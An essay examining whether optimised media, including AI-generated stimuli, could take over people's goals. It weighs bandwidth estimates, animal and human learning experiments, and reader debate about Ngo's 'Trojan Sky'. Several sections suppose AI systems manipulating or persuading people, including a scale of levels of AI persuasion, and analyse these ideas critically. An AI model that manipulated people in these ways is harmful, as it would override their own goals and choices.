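# Could optimised media take over human goal-directed behaviour? Sensory bandwidth, the search for stimuli and the limits of control

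## The claim, the main objection and the terms needed to test them

Optimised media are images, sounds, texts or sequences of these that someone selects or generates because they change what people do, feel or believe. Examples include billboards and video feeds that software reorders for each viewer. Most research on them concerns modest effects, such as a purchase or an hour spent scrolling. A more radical claim is that a capable enough optimiser, a system that searches for the options that score highest on some goal, could find stimuli that make a person pursue the optimiser's goals instead of their own. People who take the claim seriously point to how much information the eyes and ears deliver to the brain. The main objection is that a person could act in far more ways than there are possible inputs, so most of those ways have no input that would select them.

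Both positions appear most plainly in a discussion among readers of Richard Ngo's short story "Trojan Sky" (2025). In the story, patterns of light in the night sky and on the skins of certain animals overwrite the mind of anyone who watches them for a few minutes. The victims, whom the villagers call glitchers, lose human speech, and their gestures can capture onlookers in turn. A boy who seems immune helps an old man study the glitchers, until both turn out to be glitchers of a subtler kind, whose research would have produced more glitchers.

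In a comment, one reader first doubted that such a stimulus could exist, then decided that vision probably has enough bandwidth into behaviour to allow it and that the result would resemble enormously more powerful advertising. Another reader asked for the reasoning, and a third replied with four objections. Ngo thought the attack in his story worked badly because overwriting someone's cognition through a brief visual stimulus is inherently difficult, but he added that an attacker who had caught a person once could then make them stare at the sky for much longer.

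### Stopping a brain and steering one

Ngo's device has a well-known precursor in David Langford's story "BLIT", published in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. In his essay *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford traces the idea to his reading about Gödel's theorem and the failures of pattern-recognition software. Douglas Hofstadter's account of the theorem had presented the proof as a logical Trojan horse that crashes the system of mathematical proof from inside. Langford asked whether an image could similarly crash human pattern recognition and bring down the rest of the brain with it. In the story, such an image kills anyone who sees it, and terrorists need only a stencil, spray paint and protective distorting goggles to put one up.

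Other writers had explored similar ideas before Langford. The SF Encyclopedia groups "BLIT" with Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), in which a riddle puts people into a coma. Nobody can isolate the riddle from the data around it because identifying it is fatal. The story tentatively explains the riddle as a "Gödel sentence" for the human mind. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. By analogy, the riddle is an input that a mind cannot safely process. Langford never presented his own version as science. He called the combination of ideas implausible and hoped that the images would stay impossible.

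The images in Langford's "BLIT" only have to harm the people who see them. In Ngo's "Trojan Sky", the subtler glitchers hold conversations, keep notes and run experiments in the service of someone else's plan, so their memory, language and reasoning have to keep working. The difference is like that between unplugging a computer, which anyone can do, and making it do a particular job, which takes a working program. An image that killed or disabled its viewers would therefore be weak evidence that an image can give people new goals.

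A version of the claim also appears outside fiction. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, the speaker describes losing two hours at a stretch to scrolling through Twitter, where a crude algorithm only rearranges existing posts. The speaker expects that "I wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated live for one particular brain using that person's online history. The supporting evidence is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker alters, often only slightly, to make a perceiving system commit a chosen error. A small change to a photograph of a bear can make an image classifier label it a truck.

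That is suggestive, but it is far from what Ngo's story describes. The classifier misperceived its input and has no goals to lose. The speaker's examples of what might happen to people (addiction, outrage, buying whichever soda the system recommends) are also much milder than unknowingly working for someone else's ends. And the speaker immediately raises the obvious objection that people are not artificial neural networks and may not share their weaknesses.

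### Bits, bandwidth, optimisers and feedback

A stimulus is anything that someone presents to the senses, from a single image to a month of television. Comparing stimuli with the behaviour they might produce requires a measure of how much a message can specify. The unit for this in information theory is the bit. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, such as which of a friend's closed fists holds a coin. Each further bit doubles the number of options a message can distinguish, so *n* bits distinguish 2ⁿ options, and identifying one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. Finding a letter in one of eight drawers takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough if each halves the number of drawers left. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰ things, a little over a million.

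Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel carries per second, and the channel's capacity is the upper limit on that number. Someone who reads out a random telephone number conveys about 3.3 bits with each digit, since log₂ 10 is about 3.3. At two digits a second, the voice carries about 6.6 bits per second. Reading faster raises the rate until the listener starts to miss digits, when the rate is near the capacity of the channel between them.

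Bandwidth measures how finely a message can distinguish between possibilities, not how strongly it affects people. A fire alarm conveys only one bit, on or off, but it can empty an office block because the people inside already know how to leave. A page of random digits conveys over a thousand times as much information and has almost no effect. Much of the dispute about optimised media depends on the distinction between these two quantities.

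An optimiser need not be conscious or malicious. Someone who turns a shower tap back and forth until the water feels right is optimising a single setting. A route planner optimises on a larger scale, comparing thousands of journeys and returning the quickest. A program that ranks videos by how long people watch them is also an optimiser, and its owner chose the goal. Here, a capable optimiser is one that can find high-scoring options even when they are rare.

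Feedback is information about a person's reactions that the sender uses to choose the next stimulus. A comedian who sees a joke fall flat can change the next one, but a recording of the act stays the same however the audience reacts. A guessing game illustrates how much feedback can help. A player can find a whole number between one and a million in at most twenty guesses if told "higher", "lower" or "correct" after each one, but needs about half a million on average if told only "correct" or "wrong".

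One reader of "Trojan Sky" supposed that the attackers produced glitchers who barely functioned because they were broadcasting blind and could not see what went wrong. Ngo replied that machines that powerful could create people to experiment on, so a lack of data was not the problem. Both could be right about different stages. A sender might have plenty of feedback while designing a stimulus but none while a particular stranger is looking at it. The design would then have to work on someone the sender has never tested.

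### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case for takeover comes down to five premises:

1. The senses carry a large amount of information into the brain.
2. Inputs change the state of the brain, and the state of the brain determines what a person does.
3. Among all the possible inputs, at least one would make the person serve the sender's goal.
4. A capable optimiser could find such an input.
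5. The effect would outlast the exposure and prevail over the person's own goals.

The reader who defended the claim offered support for each. The reader cited an informal estimate that vision carries about eight million bits per second into the brain, and treated this as a ceiling on how much control a sender could exercise. To link input to behaviour, the reader argued that every change of mind is a change in the brain's chemistry, and that light entering the eye sets off such changes all the time. As evidence that a suitable input exists, the reader pointed to advertising, which influences people at least somewhat, to adversarial examples in machines, and to the flexibility of a brain that can mentally trace what a computer program will do.

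The reader was more cautious about the search and about persistence. Finding the input might be "a very tall order", and the behaviour it induced would have to be more reliable than the person's own agency. The reader also guessed that stimuli with such severe effects would look strange, perhaps like minutes of pulsing imagery, and that anything that looked normal would amount to very good advertising.

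The evidence that a suitable input exists is inconclusive. Advertising gives a lower bound on how much media can influence people, and the bandwidth of the eye gives an upper bound, but the two are so far apart that almost any view of human persuadability fits between them. The flexibility of the brain is just as hard to interpret. Programmers can trace a program in their heads because they spent years learning to and have decided to do it, which tells us little about whether a flickering screen could install a procedure in someone who had made no such decision.

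The premises also do not follow from one another. Keypresses carry information into a pocket calculator and change its internal state, which determines the display, but no sequence of keypresses will make it send an email. So a defender of the claim who has shown that the brain is physical and receives rich inputs still has to show that some input leads to the behaviour in question. Finding that input is a further problem. A combination safe is secure even though some number opens it, because a thief does not know which. Even a known, tested input may have no lasting effect. A loud bang makes almost anyone flinch, but a second later they are back to what they were doing.

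### Where the objections strike

The sceptical reader made four objections, and they bear on different premises.

- A stimulus that worked on one person would probably have a different effect on another, or on the same person from a different angle or in a different mood. This attacks the premise that an optimiser could find a working input, because success with one viewer would be a poor guide to the next.
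- Nobody knows of any stimulus that does to people what adversarial examples do to machines, and the images that do confuse people turn out, by objective measures, to resemble the things people mistake them for. The target here is the premise that a suitable input exists.
- Vision seems to affect behaviour by way of the judgement "this looks like X", which carries much less information than vision as a whole. The sceptic can accept every figure for the bandwidth of the eye and still deny that all this detail reaches the part of the brain that decides what to do, so the objection falls on the link between input and behaviour.
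- Because people are at least as programmable as computers, there are vastly more courses of action than possible visual inputs, so the existence of some adversarial inputs would not give a manipulator one for every purpose. This is the counting objection, and it too denies that a suitable input exists, at least for a goal that the sender is free to choose.

How much the counting objection rules out depends on whether a course of action means a single sequence of movements or a policy, a full rule for what a person does in each situation. It also depends on how much the sender wants to achieve. The defender of the claim replied that the sky in Ngo's story only has to produce one outcome, a mind that breaks down and goes on to break others, rather than arbitrary behaviour.

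Another reader questioned what kind of influence was under discussion. Computer security engineers try to separate the data a system works on from the instructions that determine how it works. This reader thought that the brain treats advertising as data, interpreting it in its own way and for its own aims, whereas Ngo's patterns act as instructions. The defender thought the separation was imperfect and a matter of degree, and offered cults as the clearest human example of data acting as instructions.

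The sceptic did not accept the comparison. Cults watch how recruits behave and reward them for it, they control much of what recruits see and hear over a long period, and their methods are simple enough for one member to explain to another. None of that resembles a pattern of light that works in minutes. The sceptic thought hypnosis, which the defender also raised, was no better as a precedent. The subject has to understand the commands and has chosen to be less critical for a while, and afterwards the brain drifts back to normal on its own. A sender who wanted the effect to last would have to install something that sustained itself against that drift, which the sceptic thought would take great precision. This is an objection to the premise of persistence, which the original four had not addressed.

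## What counts as taking over goal-directed behaviour

Before asking whether a stimulus could give someone a new goal, it helps to know how to tell whether a person or an animal has a goal. Saving for a house plainly serves a goal and drumming one's fingers usually does not, but a lot of behaviour is harder to classify. Psychologists who study animal learning have a test for such cases that works on subjects that cannot explain their behaviour.

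### The devaluation test

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the earned food was sucrose pellets, and injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, caused the aversion. Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

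Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that the result is informative because the food was withheld in that last stage. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that it now brought something nasty. Without pellets, a rat had to combine two things it had already learned, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are disgusting. The control group rules out that illness had made the rats sluggish, and a later test, in which pressing produced pellets again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

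Goal-directed behaviour is action that changes when the value of its outcome changes, or when the link between the action and the outcome changes. For example, someone who walks to a café every morning is acting in a goal-directed way if they stop when they no longer like coffee or when the café closes.

Habits fail this test, because after long training rats keep pressing a lever for pellets they would refuse to eat. The amount of training needed varies widely. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough when the lever is always available, whereas rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after more than a thousand. About half of those tones ended without a reward. Rats that could earn at least one reward during every tone did form a habit, and Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.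 An unexpected reward or new surroundings can restore goal-directed control.

One complication in applying the test to people is that a plan can run for a while on an out-of-date estimate of what its outcome is worth. In earlier work, Balleine and Dickinson found that rats that fell ill once after drinking sucrose kept pressing the lever for it until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. In the 2005 experiments, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After one bout of illness, they cut back on the second action straight away, but on the first only if they had tasted the sucrose again. So if a gambler keeps playing after hearing the true odds, we cannot conclude from that alone that the gambling is a habit, still less that someone else's goal is driving it.

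### Cues that pull on existing goals

*General Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in humans* gives the example of a fast-food sign that may lead someone to buy a hamburger. Psychologists call this kind of effect Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. In a typical experiment, people learn that pressing a certain button earns a certain reward. Separately, with no button to press, they learn that a certain picture goes with the same reward. When they then see the picture while choosing between buttons, they press the button that earns that reward more often, although nobody taught them to press it when the picture appeared. This is specific transfer. In general transfer, the cue also raises effort towards other rewards, as when someone sees a burger sign and goes to the nearest restaurant of any kind.

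Researchers disagree about how far these effects depend on what the person currently wants. In *Alcohol devaluation has dissociable effects on distinct components of alcohol behaviour*, Rose, Brown and colleagues (2018) gave 62 social drinkers a sip of lager, with a very bitter additive for half of them. The bitter sip made people choose alcohol over a soft drink less often. Yet a picture of lager still pushed their choices towards alcohol, and not reliably less than in the group that had tasted normal lager. In *Motivational control of habits*, by Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), 41 participants played stockbrokers who earned three fictitious currencies. A shape associated with one currency made them press the button that earned it, but this effect disappeared when the experimenters announced that the currency had become worthless.

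The strength of the devaluation may explain the difference. Eder and colleagues point out that a worthless currency has no value left, while milder treatments leave part of the reward's value intact. That fits the lager experiment, in which participants believed they were earning normal beer to take home. Conflicting results in rats leave the question open. In *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Lingawi, Berman and colleagues, 2022), specific transfer survived after the animals had eaten their fill of the food in question, but in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* (Panayi and Killcross, 2022), it did not.

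Beliefs also affect how cues influence behaviour, at least in people. In Eder and Mitschke's (2025) *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer of control over fight or flight decisions*, players learned which monsters lived in which surroundings. The surroundings then influenced whether players attacked or fled from a monster they could not see. When new instructions swapped the monsters' homes, the influence reversed without retraining.

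Media can strengthen cues of this kind. In *Dawn of the dread*, threatening scenes in cinematic virtual reality increased general transfer but not specific transfer. In all these experiments, though, the cues changed how often or how hard people and rats worked for things they already had some reason to seek, and did not give them anything new to seek.

### What a stimulus can change

A stimulus can do at least five things to a person, and people arguing about optimised media often conflate them. Suppose a woman who is saving to open a bakery passes a large advertising screen every morning.

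A sudden flash on the screen captures her attention, but she walks on with the same plans. If the flicker gives her a migraine that keeps her in bed for a day, the screen has disrupted her functioning. It has kept her from her goals without giving her new ones. If a fake news report convinces her that her bank is about to fail, it has changed a belief. She withdraws her savings to protect the bakery, even though this may also be what the screen's owner wanted. If weeks of attractive pictures make her fonder of rye bread, the screen has changed a preference, and the bakery will sell more rye.

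Installing a goal would go further. She would give up the bakery, or keep it only for the income, and start planning how to achieve something the owner of the screen wants, such as the election of a particular candidate. She would find ways round obstacles and pass up things she used to care about. Only this is takeover in the strict sense, meaning a lasting state in which a person's planning serves a goal that the sender chose and that the person would have rejected before exposure.

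The boundary between changing a preference and installing a goal is not sharp. A taste for rye could in principle become a goal if it grew until someone organised their life around it. The devaluation experiment itself changes a preference, since the experimenters made rats dislike a food and the rats then used their own capacity to plan to adjust their behaviour. The working difference here is whether the new preference adjusts plans the person already had or reorganises them around something else.

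Changing a person's beliefs can fall short of taking over their behaviour, because a deceived person can do everything the deceiver wants for reasons entirely their own. The same is true of threats and payments. An official who takes a bribe to approve a building still has the same goals as before, including getting money. The LessWrong essay *my brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes from an experiment that the most effective persuasion is a credible bribe or blackmail threat, since the target need not see any merit in what the persuader wants.

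We can use the logic of the devaluation test to tell deception from takeover. If the deceived woman learns that her bank is sound, she will put the money back, because withdrawing it no longer helps the bakery. The truth about her bank would not matter to a woman whose goal had really changed, but if the candidate dropped out of the race, she would stop campaigning or switch to whatever now served the same end.

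Deception can be just as dangerous as changing a person's goals, since a deceived engineer can shut down a power station as thoroughly as one who has adopted the sender's goal. But a deceiver has to maintain the false belief and invent a new pretext for each task, whereas a person who shared the sender's goal would work out the next step unprompted.

### How strong persuasion might become

These possibilities also differ in strength. One informal scale uses levels to describe how far an AI system could get if it could only write or speak.

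| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman |
| Ordinary human | Do about as well as an acquaintance who really wants something, or a dealership's best car salesman |
| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and give someone goals completely unlike their earlier ones |
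| Hypnotic, through scale | Do the same to great numbers of people at once, with a different appeal for each |
| Hypnotic, in the full sense | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| Arbitrary behavioural control | Make a body do anything it is capable of, so that one noise moves an arm an inch and another makes the listener swing an axe |

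The scale's author would be surprised if anything above hypnotic persuasion through scale were possible, and very surprised if arbitrary control were. The argument starts from a remark by the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. The author largely agrees, and thinks that intelligence cannot always make up for a narrow channel. In the author's view, a superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces.

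The main doubt about the fully hypnotic level is whether influence that works on willing people also works on unwilling ones. A good salesman can sell a car to someone who wants one, but selling one to someone who does not is close to impossible. The author suspects that hypnosis likewise works only on people who are ready for it.

Arbitrary control faces further obstacles. Brains may be like the weather, too chaotic to steer precisely for more than a short time. Simulating one may take more computation than anyone could ever have. And a persuader may be unable to learn enough about the brain through conversation, or to get enough information into it. The author compares this to two computers that show identical pixels and accept identical inputs, although one runs Linux and the other Windows. An attack that works on one will generally fail on the other, and the attacker can't tell from the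 screen which is which. Researchers have set off seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they did this by making those neurons sensitive to light and shining light directly on the exposed brain. Even then, a seizure is a much cruder outcome than walking across a room and picking something up.

These are good reasons to doubt that a noise could move an arm an inch to the left, but weaker reasons to doubt takeover, which does not require that kind of precision. Someone whose arm moved at the sound of a tone would not be pursuing a goal. The movement would fail the devaluation test, and whoever sent the tones would have to do all the planning, whereas a person with an installed goal would do the planning themselves. On this scale, takeover first appears at the level of the charismatic leader, whose followers may devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen.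 Caplan's remark does not rule out this kind of takeover either, because ten words are a very small stimulus and suicide is one of the things people resist most strongly.

The author also doubts whether charismatic leaders took over their followers' goals. Their power may have come less from their words than from their circumstances, including the means to put a poster on every street corner. Carl Jung thought that Hitler gave voice to something his followers already felt, which suggests that they were waiting for such a leader. Rasputin's hold over the Russian imperial couple rested largely on their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son. It is not clear that either man installed a goal in anyone. The Tsar and Tsarina wanted their son to live before they met Rasputin, and followers who were already hoping for a leader like Hitler would not have rejected his goals beforehand. So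 the historical record at this level may contain fewer takeovers than it appears to.

### Data and instructions in a brain

The reader of "Trojan Sky" who separated data from instructions called them the data plane and the control plane, as security engineers do. For example, a web form that asks for a surname should treat whatever the visitor types as a surname. If the visitor types a database command and a badly written program runs it, data has crossed into the control plane, and the visitor may be able to read or delete the whole database.

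The reader's example of such a crossing in a person was the screensnake, an animal in Ngo's story whose skin patterns entrance people. The victim's brain stops processing the pattern as a snake's colouring. The reader was less sure about very low sounds, around 19 cycles per second, which are said to cause dread. These sounds might bypass interpretation, or they might trigger an old and useful response to caves and large predators.

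The distinction captures part of what makes the screensnakes frightening, but it does not describe the brain well. Many computers keep programs and data in the same memory and separate them by marking some regions as ones the processor must not execute. Nobody has found a comparable marking in the brain. Synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals, process what a person sees and hears, and they also change as the person learns. When a child learns that stoves are hot, the same tissue processes the input and changes how the child will act in future.

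Animal experiments show how ordinary this is. Bouton notes that as rats practise pressing a lever for food, control over the action shifts from one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, to another. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats learned to associate one set of surroundings with junk food and another with ordinary chow. In the junk-food surroundings, they no longer favoured a lever whose food they still valued over one whose food had lost its value. A cue they associated with chow restored the preference. By the engineer's definition, both the surroundings and the cue acted on the control plane, since they changed how the rats chose.

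If altering the control plane counted as takeover, every lesson and every change of scene would qualify. The reader who defended the takeover claim was therefore right that the separation between data and instructions is a matter of degree. But this supports the claim less than it might seem to, because the lack of a barrier doesn't mean an outsider can write whatever instructions they like. The junk-food surroundings stopped the rats from using one way of choosing, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they could have made the rats want whatever the experimenters chose. In the currency experiment, the shapes seemed to trigger button presses directly, but one sentence about exchange rates was enough to stop the effect.

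A better test of any influence on a person is whether it still depends on what they want and believe. The effect of the fake news report about the bank depends on a false belief, so correcting that belief undoes the effect. An influence that persisted through every correction and every change in the person's wants would be much closer to what the reader meant by control.

### Applying the definitions

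A fire alarm makes hundreds of people stop what they are doing and go where the building's owner wants them. It captures their attention and changes their belief about whether the building is safe. They leave because they want to stay alive. If the manager announces that the alarm is faulty, they go back to their desks, so their behaviour was goal-directed throughout and served their own goal.

A seizure only disrupts function. Broadcasts have caused seizures in some viewers, which proves that images can drastically affect the brain. But the convulsions do not change with the value of any outcome, and they do not carry out anyone's plan. At most, an attacker could use a seizure to incapacitate someone.

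Compulsive scrolling is harder to classify because it seems to serve the platform's aim of keeping people watching, sometimes long after they have stopped enjoying it. A devaluation test would show whether they put the phone down once the feed gets dull. People who stop are acting on a preference, even if they regret it, while those who continue may be scrolling out of habit or responding to cues like the ones in the transfer experiments. Researchers have begun to study such cues in related behaviour. *When cues take the wheel* reviews the evidence on alcohol, gambling, binge eating and internet gaming, and *Measuring cue-elicited responding in the context of gaming and online shopping* (Schmid, Schaar and colleagues, 2025) assesses a short transfer test.

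Whatever its cause, scrolling involves no planning on the platform's behalf. Heavy gamblers come closer to having their goal-directed behaviour taken over, since they may borrow and lie to keep playing, planning a great deal for something they would once have rejected. Even so, their goal is to play, not to earn revenue for the casino. If another casino offered them unlimited free play, most would accept regardless of the first casino's losses.

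A fraud victim can show more initiative than any of these people. Take a grandmother who sends her savings to a caller posing as her grandson. She may argue with the bank clerk and hide the payments from her family because the caller asked her to. To anyone watching, all her planning serves the caller. But she stops when her real grandson telephones. The caller had changed only her beliefs, since her goal was always to help her grandson.

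The religious convert is the one case that can meet the strict definition. Conversion can lead a person to plan their life for decades around goals that a missionary hoped they would adopt and that they would once have dismissed. Some conversions don't meet the definition, because the convert was already looking for a faith and would not have rejected it. Other converts always wanted to live rightly and mainly changed their beliefs about what that requires. But some acquire a goal they did not care about before, and keep it after their original reasons for believing have faded.

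That result may seem unfair to converts, who often reflect carefully and are glad of the change. It follows because the definition depends on where a goal came from and whether the person would have accepted it earlier, not on whether they had good reasons for adopting it. Requiring the sender to bypass the person's reasoning would exclude the thoughtful convert, but it would also make takeover much harder to identify, because observers rarely agree on which influences count as reasons. Under the current definition, conversion is evidence that a person can take on another's goal and keep it. However, missionaries often have months of conversation and the support of a welcoming congregation, and a sequence of images would have neither.

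## How much information reaches a person through sight, hearing and language

The case for takeover assumes that the senses carry a great deal of information into the brain. The reader who defended the claim estimated that vision carries about eight million bits per second and treated that as the upper limit on what a sender could control. The estimate is fair for the optic nerve. The rate may be two hundred times higher in the eye's light-sensitive cells, and it falls to about ten bits per second by the time someone types a sentence. How much a sender could control depends on which of these stages the influence has to pass through.

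The estimates use a definition that *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* takes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The rate of transmission is the amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the input, divided by the time taken. Suppose a caller on a bad line reads out one of eight equally likely words and the listener can narrow it down to two. The listener's uncertainty falls from three bits to one, so the call carries two bits. If the listener had already known the word, the call would have carried no information.

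Noise and predictability therefore lower the rate. Everyday inputs usually use much less than a channel's full capacity, but an optimiser can choose inputs that use more of it.

### From the eye to the cortex

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) starts with the cones, the cells people use to see in daylight. A cone responds to light by changing its voltage over a range of about 100 millivolts. In good light the voltage fluctuates randomly by about 1 millivolt, so the cell can signal roughly 100 distinguishable levels. The signal can change about 20 times a second.

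The standard formula for the capacity of such a channel is *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *B* is the range of frequencies it can carry and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power rises with the square of voltage, so the voltage ratio of 100 here gives a power ratio of 10,000. One cone therefore has a capacity of about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second.

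The cones would reach that rate only if an image made each one swing through its whole range independently of its neighbours, but in real scenes nearby points on a wall or a face tend to be about equally bright. The retina also compresses the signal before it leaves the eye. The optic nerve has only about a million fibres, one for each of the retina's output cells, and they carry brief electrical pulses called spikes instead of continuous voltages. Strong stimuli can drive these cells at an average of 50 spikes a second, and each spike carries about two bits. Zheng and Meister therefore put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less.

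In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured how much information the retina's output cells transmit in response to natural images. They recorded from guinea-pig retinas while projecting short films that imitated moving objects, the animal's own motion and the jumps and tremors of its eyes. Each film lasted less than half a minute and ran 60 to 100 times. The repeats let them separate signal from noise, since any difference in a cell's response to the same moment of the same film had to be noise. Subtracting this noise from the total variation in firing left 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on the type of cell.

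They then multiplied the rate for each type by the number of such cells. The type with the highest rate has about 6,000 cells, which at 13 bits per second each contribute 78,000 bits per second. The total for the whole nerve, with about 100,000 fibres, was roughly 875,000 bits per second. A human optic nerve has ten times as many fibres, which suggests about 8.75 million bits per second. Koch and colleagues compared this to an Ethernet connection. The reader's figure of eight million probably comes from this calculation.

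This figure is rough because Koch and colleagues treated the cells as independent, although their signals partly overlap, and because extending the result from guinea pigs to people assumes that the cells of both species transmit at similar rates. Measured rates also vary between experiments. *Efficiency of information transmission by retinal ganglion cells* reports 21 bits per second for guinea-pig cells that fire briskly and 13 for sluggish ones. Rabbit cells responding to flashes of light transmitted only two or three, according to a study described in *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*. Across a million fibres, these rates would give between 2 million and 21 million bits per second.

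The reader's figure also describes ordinary scenes, so it isn't strictly a ceiling. Koch and colleagues found that the cells used only 26% of the capacity their firing rates allowed in theory. Noise took up 65%, and regularities in the firing took up the other 9%. An optimiser probably couldn't reduce the noise inside the cells much, but it could show images that made them fire faster. The ceiling for one eye is therefore between about 9 million bits per second and Zheng and Meister's 100 million.

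Estimates differ more widely on how much information then reaches the cortex. According to *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's intrinsic activity, one million bits per second leave the retina but only 10,000 reach the input layer of the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. One million bits per second is one bit per second for each optic nerve fibre, well below what Koch and colleagues recorded, so the review's figure for the cortex may also be too low. Zheng and Meister think the signals reach the primary visual cortex with little loss.

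Even if the figure of 10,000 is right, it does not limit everything vision can do, because some fibres run from the retina straight to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze. In rodents, this structure also plays a part in decisions to approach or avoid an unfamiliar object.

### Hearing and language

There is less evidence on the ear. The human auditory nerve has about 30,000 fibres. If each carried 50 spikes a second at two bits per spike, as in the calculation for the eye, the nerve could carry about three million bits per second. But those assumptions may not suit the ear. Koch and colleagues mention frog experiments in which auditory fibres sometimes used about 90% of their coding capacity for natural sounds, three times the share Koch's team found in the eye.

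A CD stores about 1.4 million bits per second (44,100 samples of 16 bits for each of two channels), and software can discard most of this data with little audible difference. So listeners notice far less than the few million bits per second that the ear may deliver.

The words in a message carry even less information, by a wide margin. A character picked at random from 26 letters and a space would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. English is much more predictable than that. A reader who sees "once upon a ti" can guess the next letter. Zheng and Meister use a figure of about one bit per character, taken from Shannon's 1951 work on the information in printed English.

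Zheng and Meister calculate the rate of reading from eye movements. A reader's eyes typically rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters, which gives 28 to 45 letters a second. At one bit per letter, that is 28 to 45 bits a second.

Counting words gives a lower estimate. Zheng and Meister also say that speed readers can triple their rate to 700 words a minute, which implies a normal rate of about 233. At five characters to a word, that is 19 characters a second, or 19 bits a second at one bit per character. This estimate may be lower because successive glances overlap and the eyes sometimes jump back. People who read much faster than normal understand less of the text.

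Speech is no faster. The recommended pace for narrating a lesson, 160 words a minute, works out at 13 bits per second by the same method. Zheng and Meister also cite a 2019 study by Coupé and colleagues that found a rate of 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Fast speech tends to consist of common words that carry less information, which helps keep the rate steady. The 39-bit figure does not account for much of the redundancy in language, so the true rate is lower.

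Three months of conversation with a missionary, at an hour a day and 13 bits per second, would come to about four million bits. An optic nerve carries that much in half a second, at the rate extrapolated from guinea pigs. Yet the conversation may convert someone and change the direction of their life, which half a second of scenery almost never does.

### What people notice and remember

People cannot report most of what their eyes take in. The eye resolves much less detail a few degrees from the centre of gaze, even though the whole scene seems sharp and colourful. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by staring at one letter on a page and counting how many letters on either side are still recognisable. *The restless brain* puts the bandwidth of visual awareness at 100 bits per second or less.

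Zheng and Meister describe a 1956 experiment that produced a similar estimate. Fifty people saw frames of 16 line drawings for half a second. All of them recognised at least one object and most recognised two, but only one person named three. If each object is one of about a thousand that an adult can readily name, identifying it takes about ten bits, so recognising two in half a second gives a rate of about 40 bits per second. The true rate may be lower, because viewers could keep identifying objects after the drawings had vanished.

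People do worse still when the stimuli have no familiar names. In experiments where they identify one stimulus at a time from a fixed set, they transmit about 2.5 bits on average, according to *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*. This is roughly equivalent to telling six stimuli apart without error.

The sceptical reader of "Trojan Sky" thought that vision affects behaviour through the judgement "this looks like X". Such judgements carry far less information than vision as a whole. Deciding which of a thousand kinds of object is in a photograph yields about ten bits, whereas each digital photograph in one well-known test of image-recognition software contains about 1.2 million bits. If all visual influence depended on such judgements, a sender would have tens of bits per second to work with. These figures don't show whether a stimulus could affect behaviour without such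 a judgement.

The reader who defended the claim knew of the estimate that behaviour runs at ten bits per second, but guessed that people take in much more information than they put out, because they are forming memories all the time. Records from memory competitions are evidence against this, at least for memories that people can recall. The world record for binary digits is 1,467 recalled after five minutes of study, or about 5 bits per second. A pack of cards can be in any of 52! orders, or about 2²²⁶, and the 2018 record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Someone who absorbed ten bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than four gigabytes.

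But competitions measure only what people can reproduce on demand. Someone might forget every scene of a film about sharks and still come away a little more afraid of them. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning involves very little information. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. An animal that learns that edges lie within a 40-degree range, instead of the full 180 degrees, gains only log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information.

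That seems right for general features of a scene, such as the angles of its edges, but it sets no limit on what people might absorb about particular things. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious stimuli could in principle shape the brain at a higher rate, but they add that nobody has convincingly proposed how this would happen.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's best-known figure, ten bits per second, is for behaviour. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters to a word, that is ten keystrokes a second, and each character of English carries about one bit. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this means a typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, because this doesn't change the text. Typists depend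 on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

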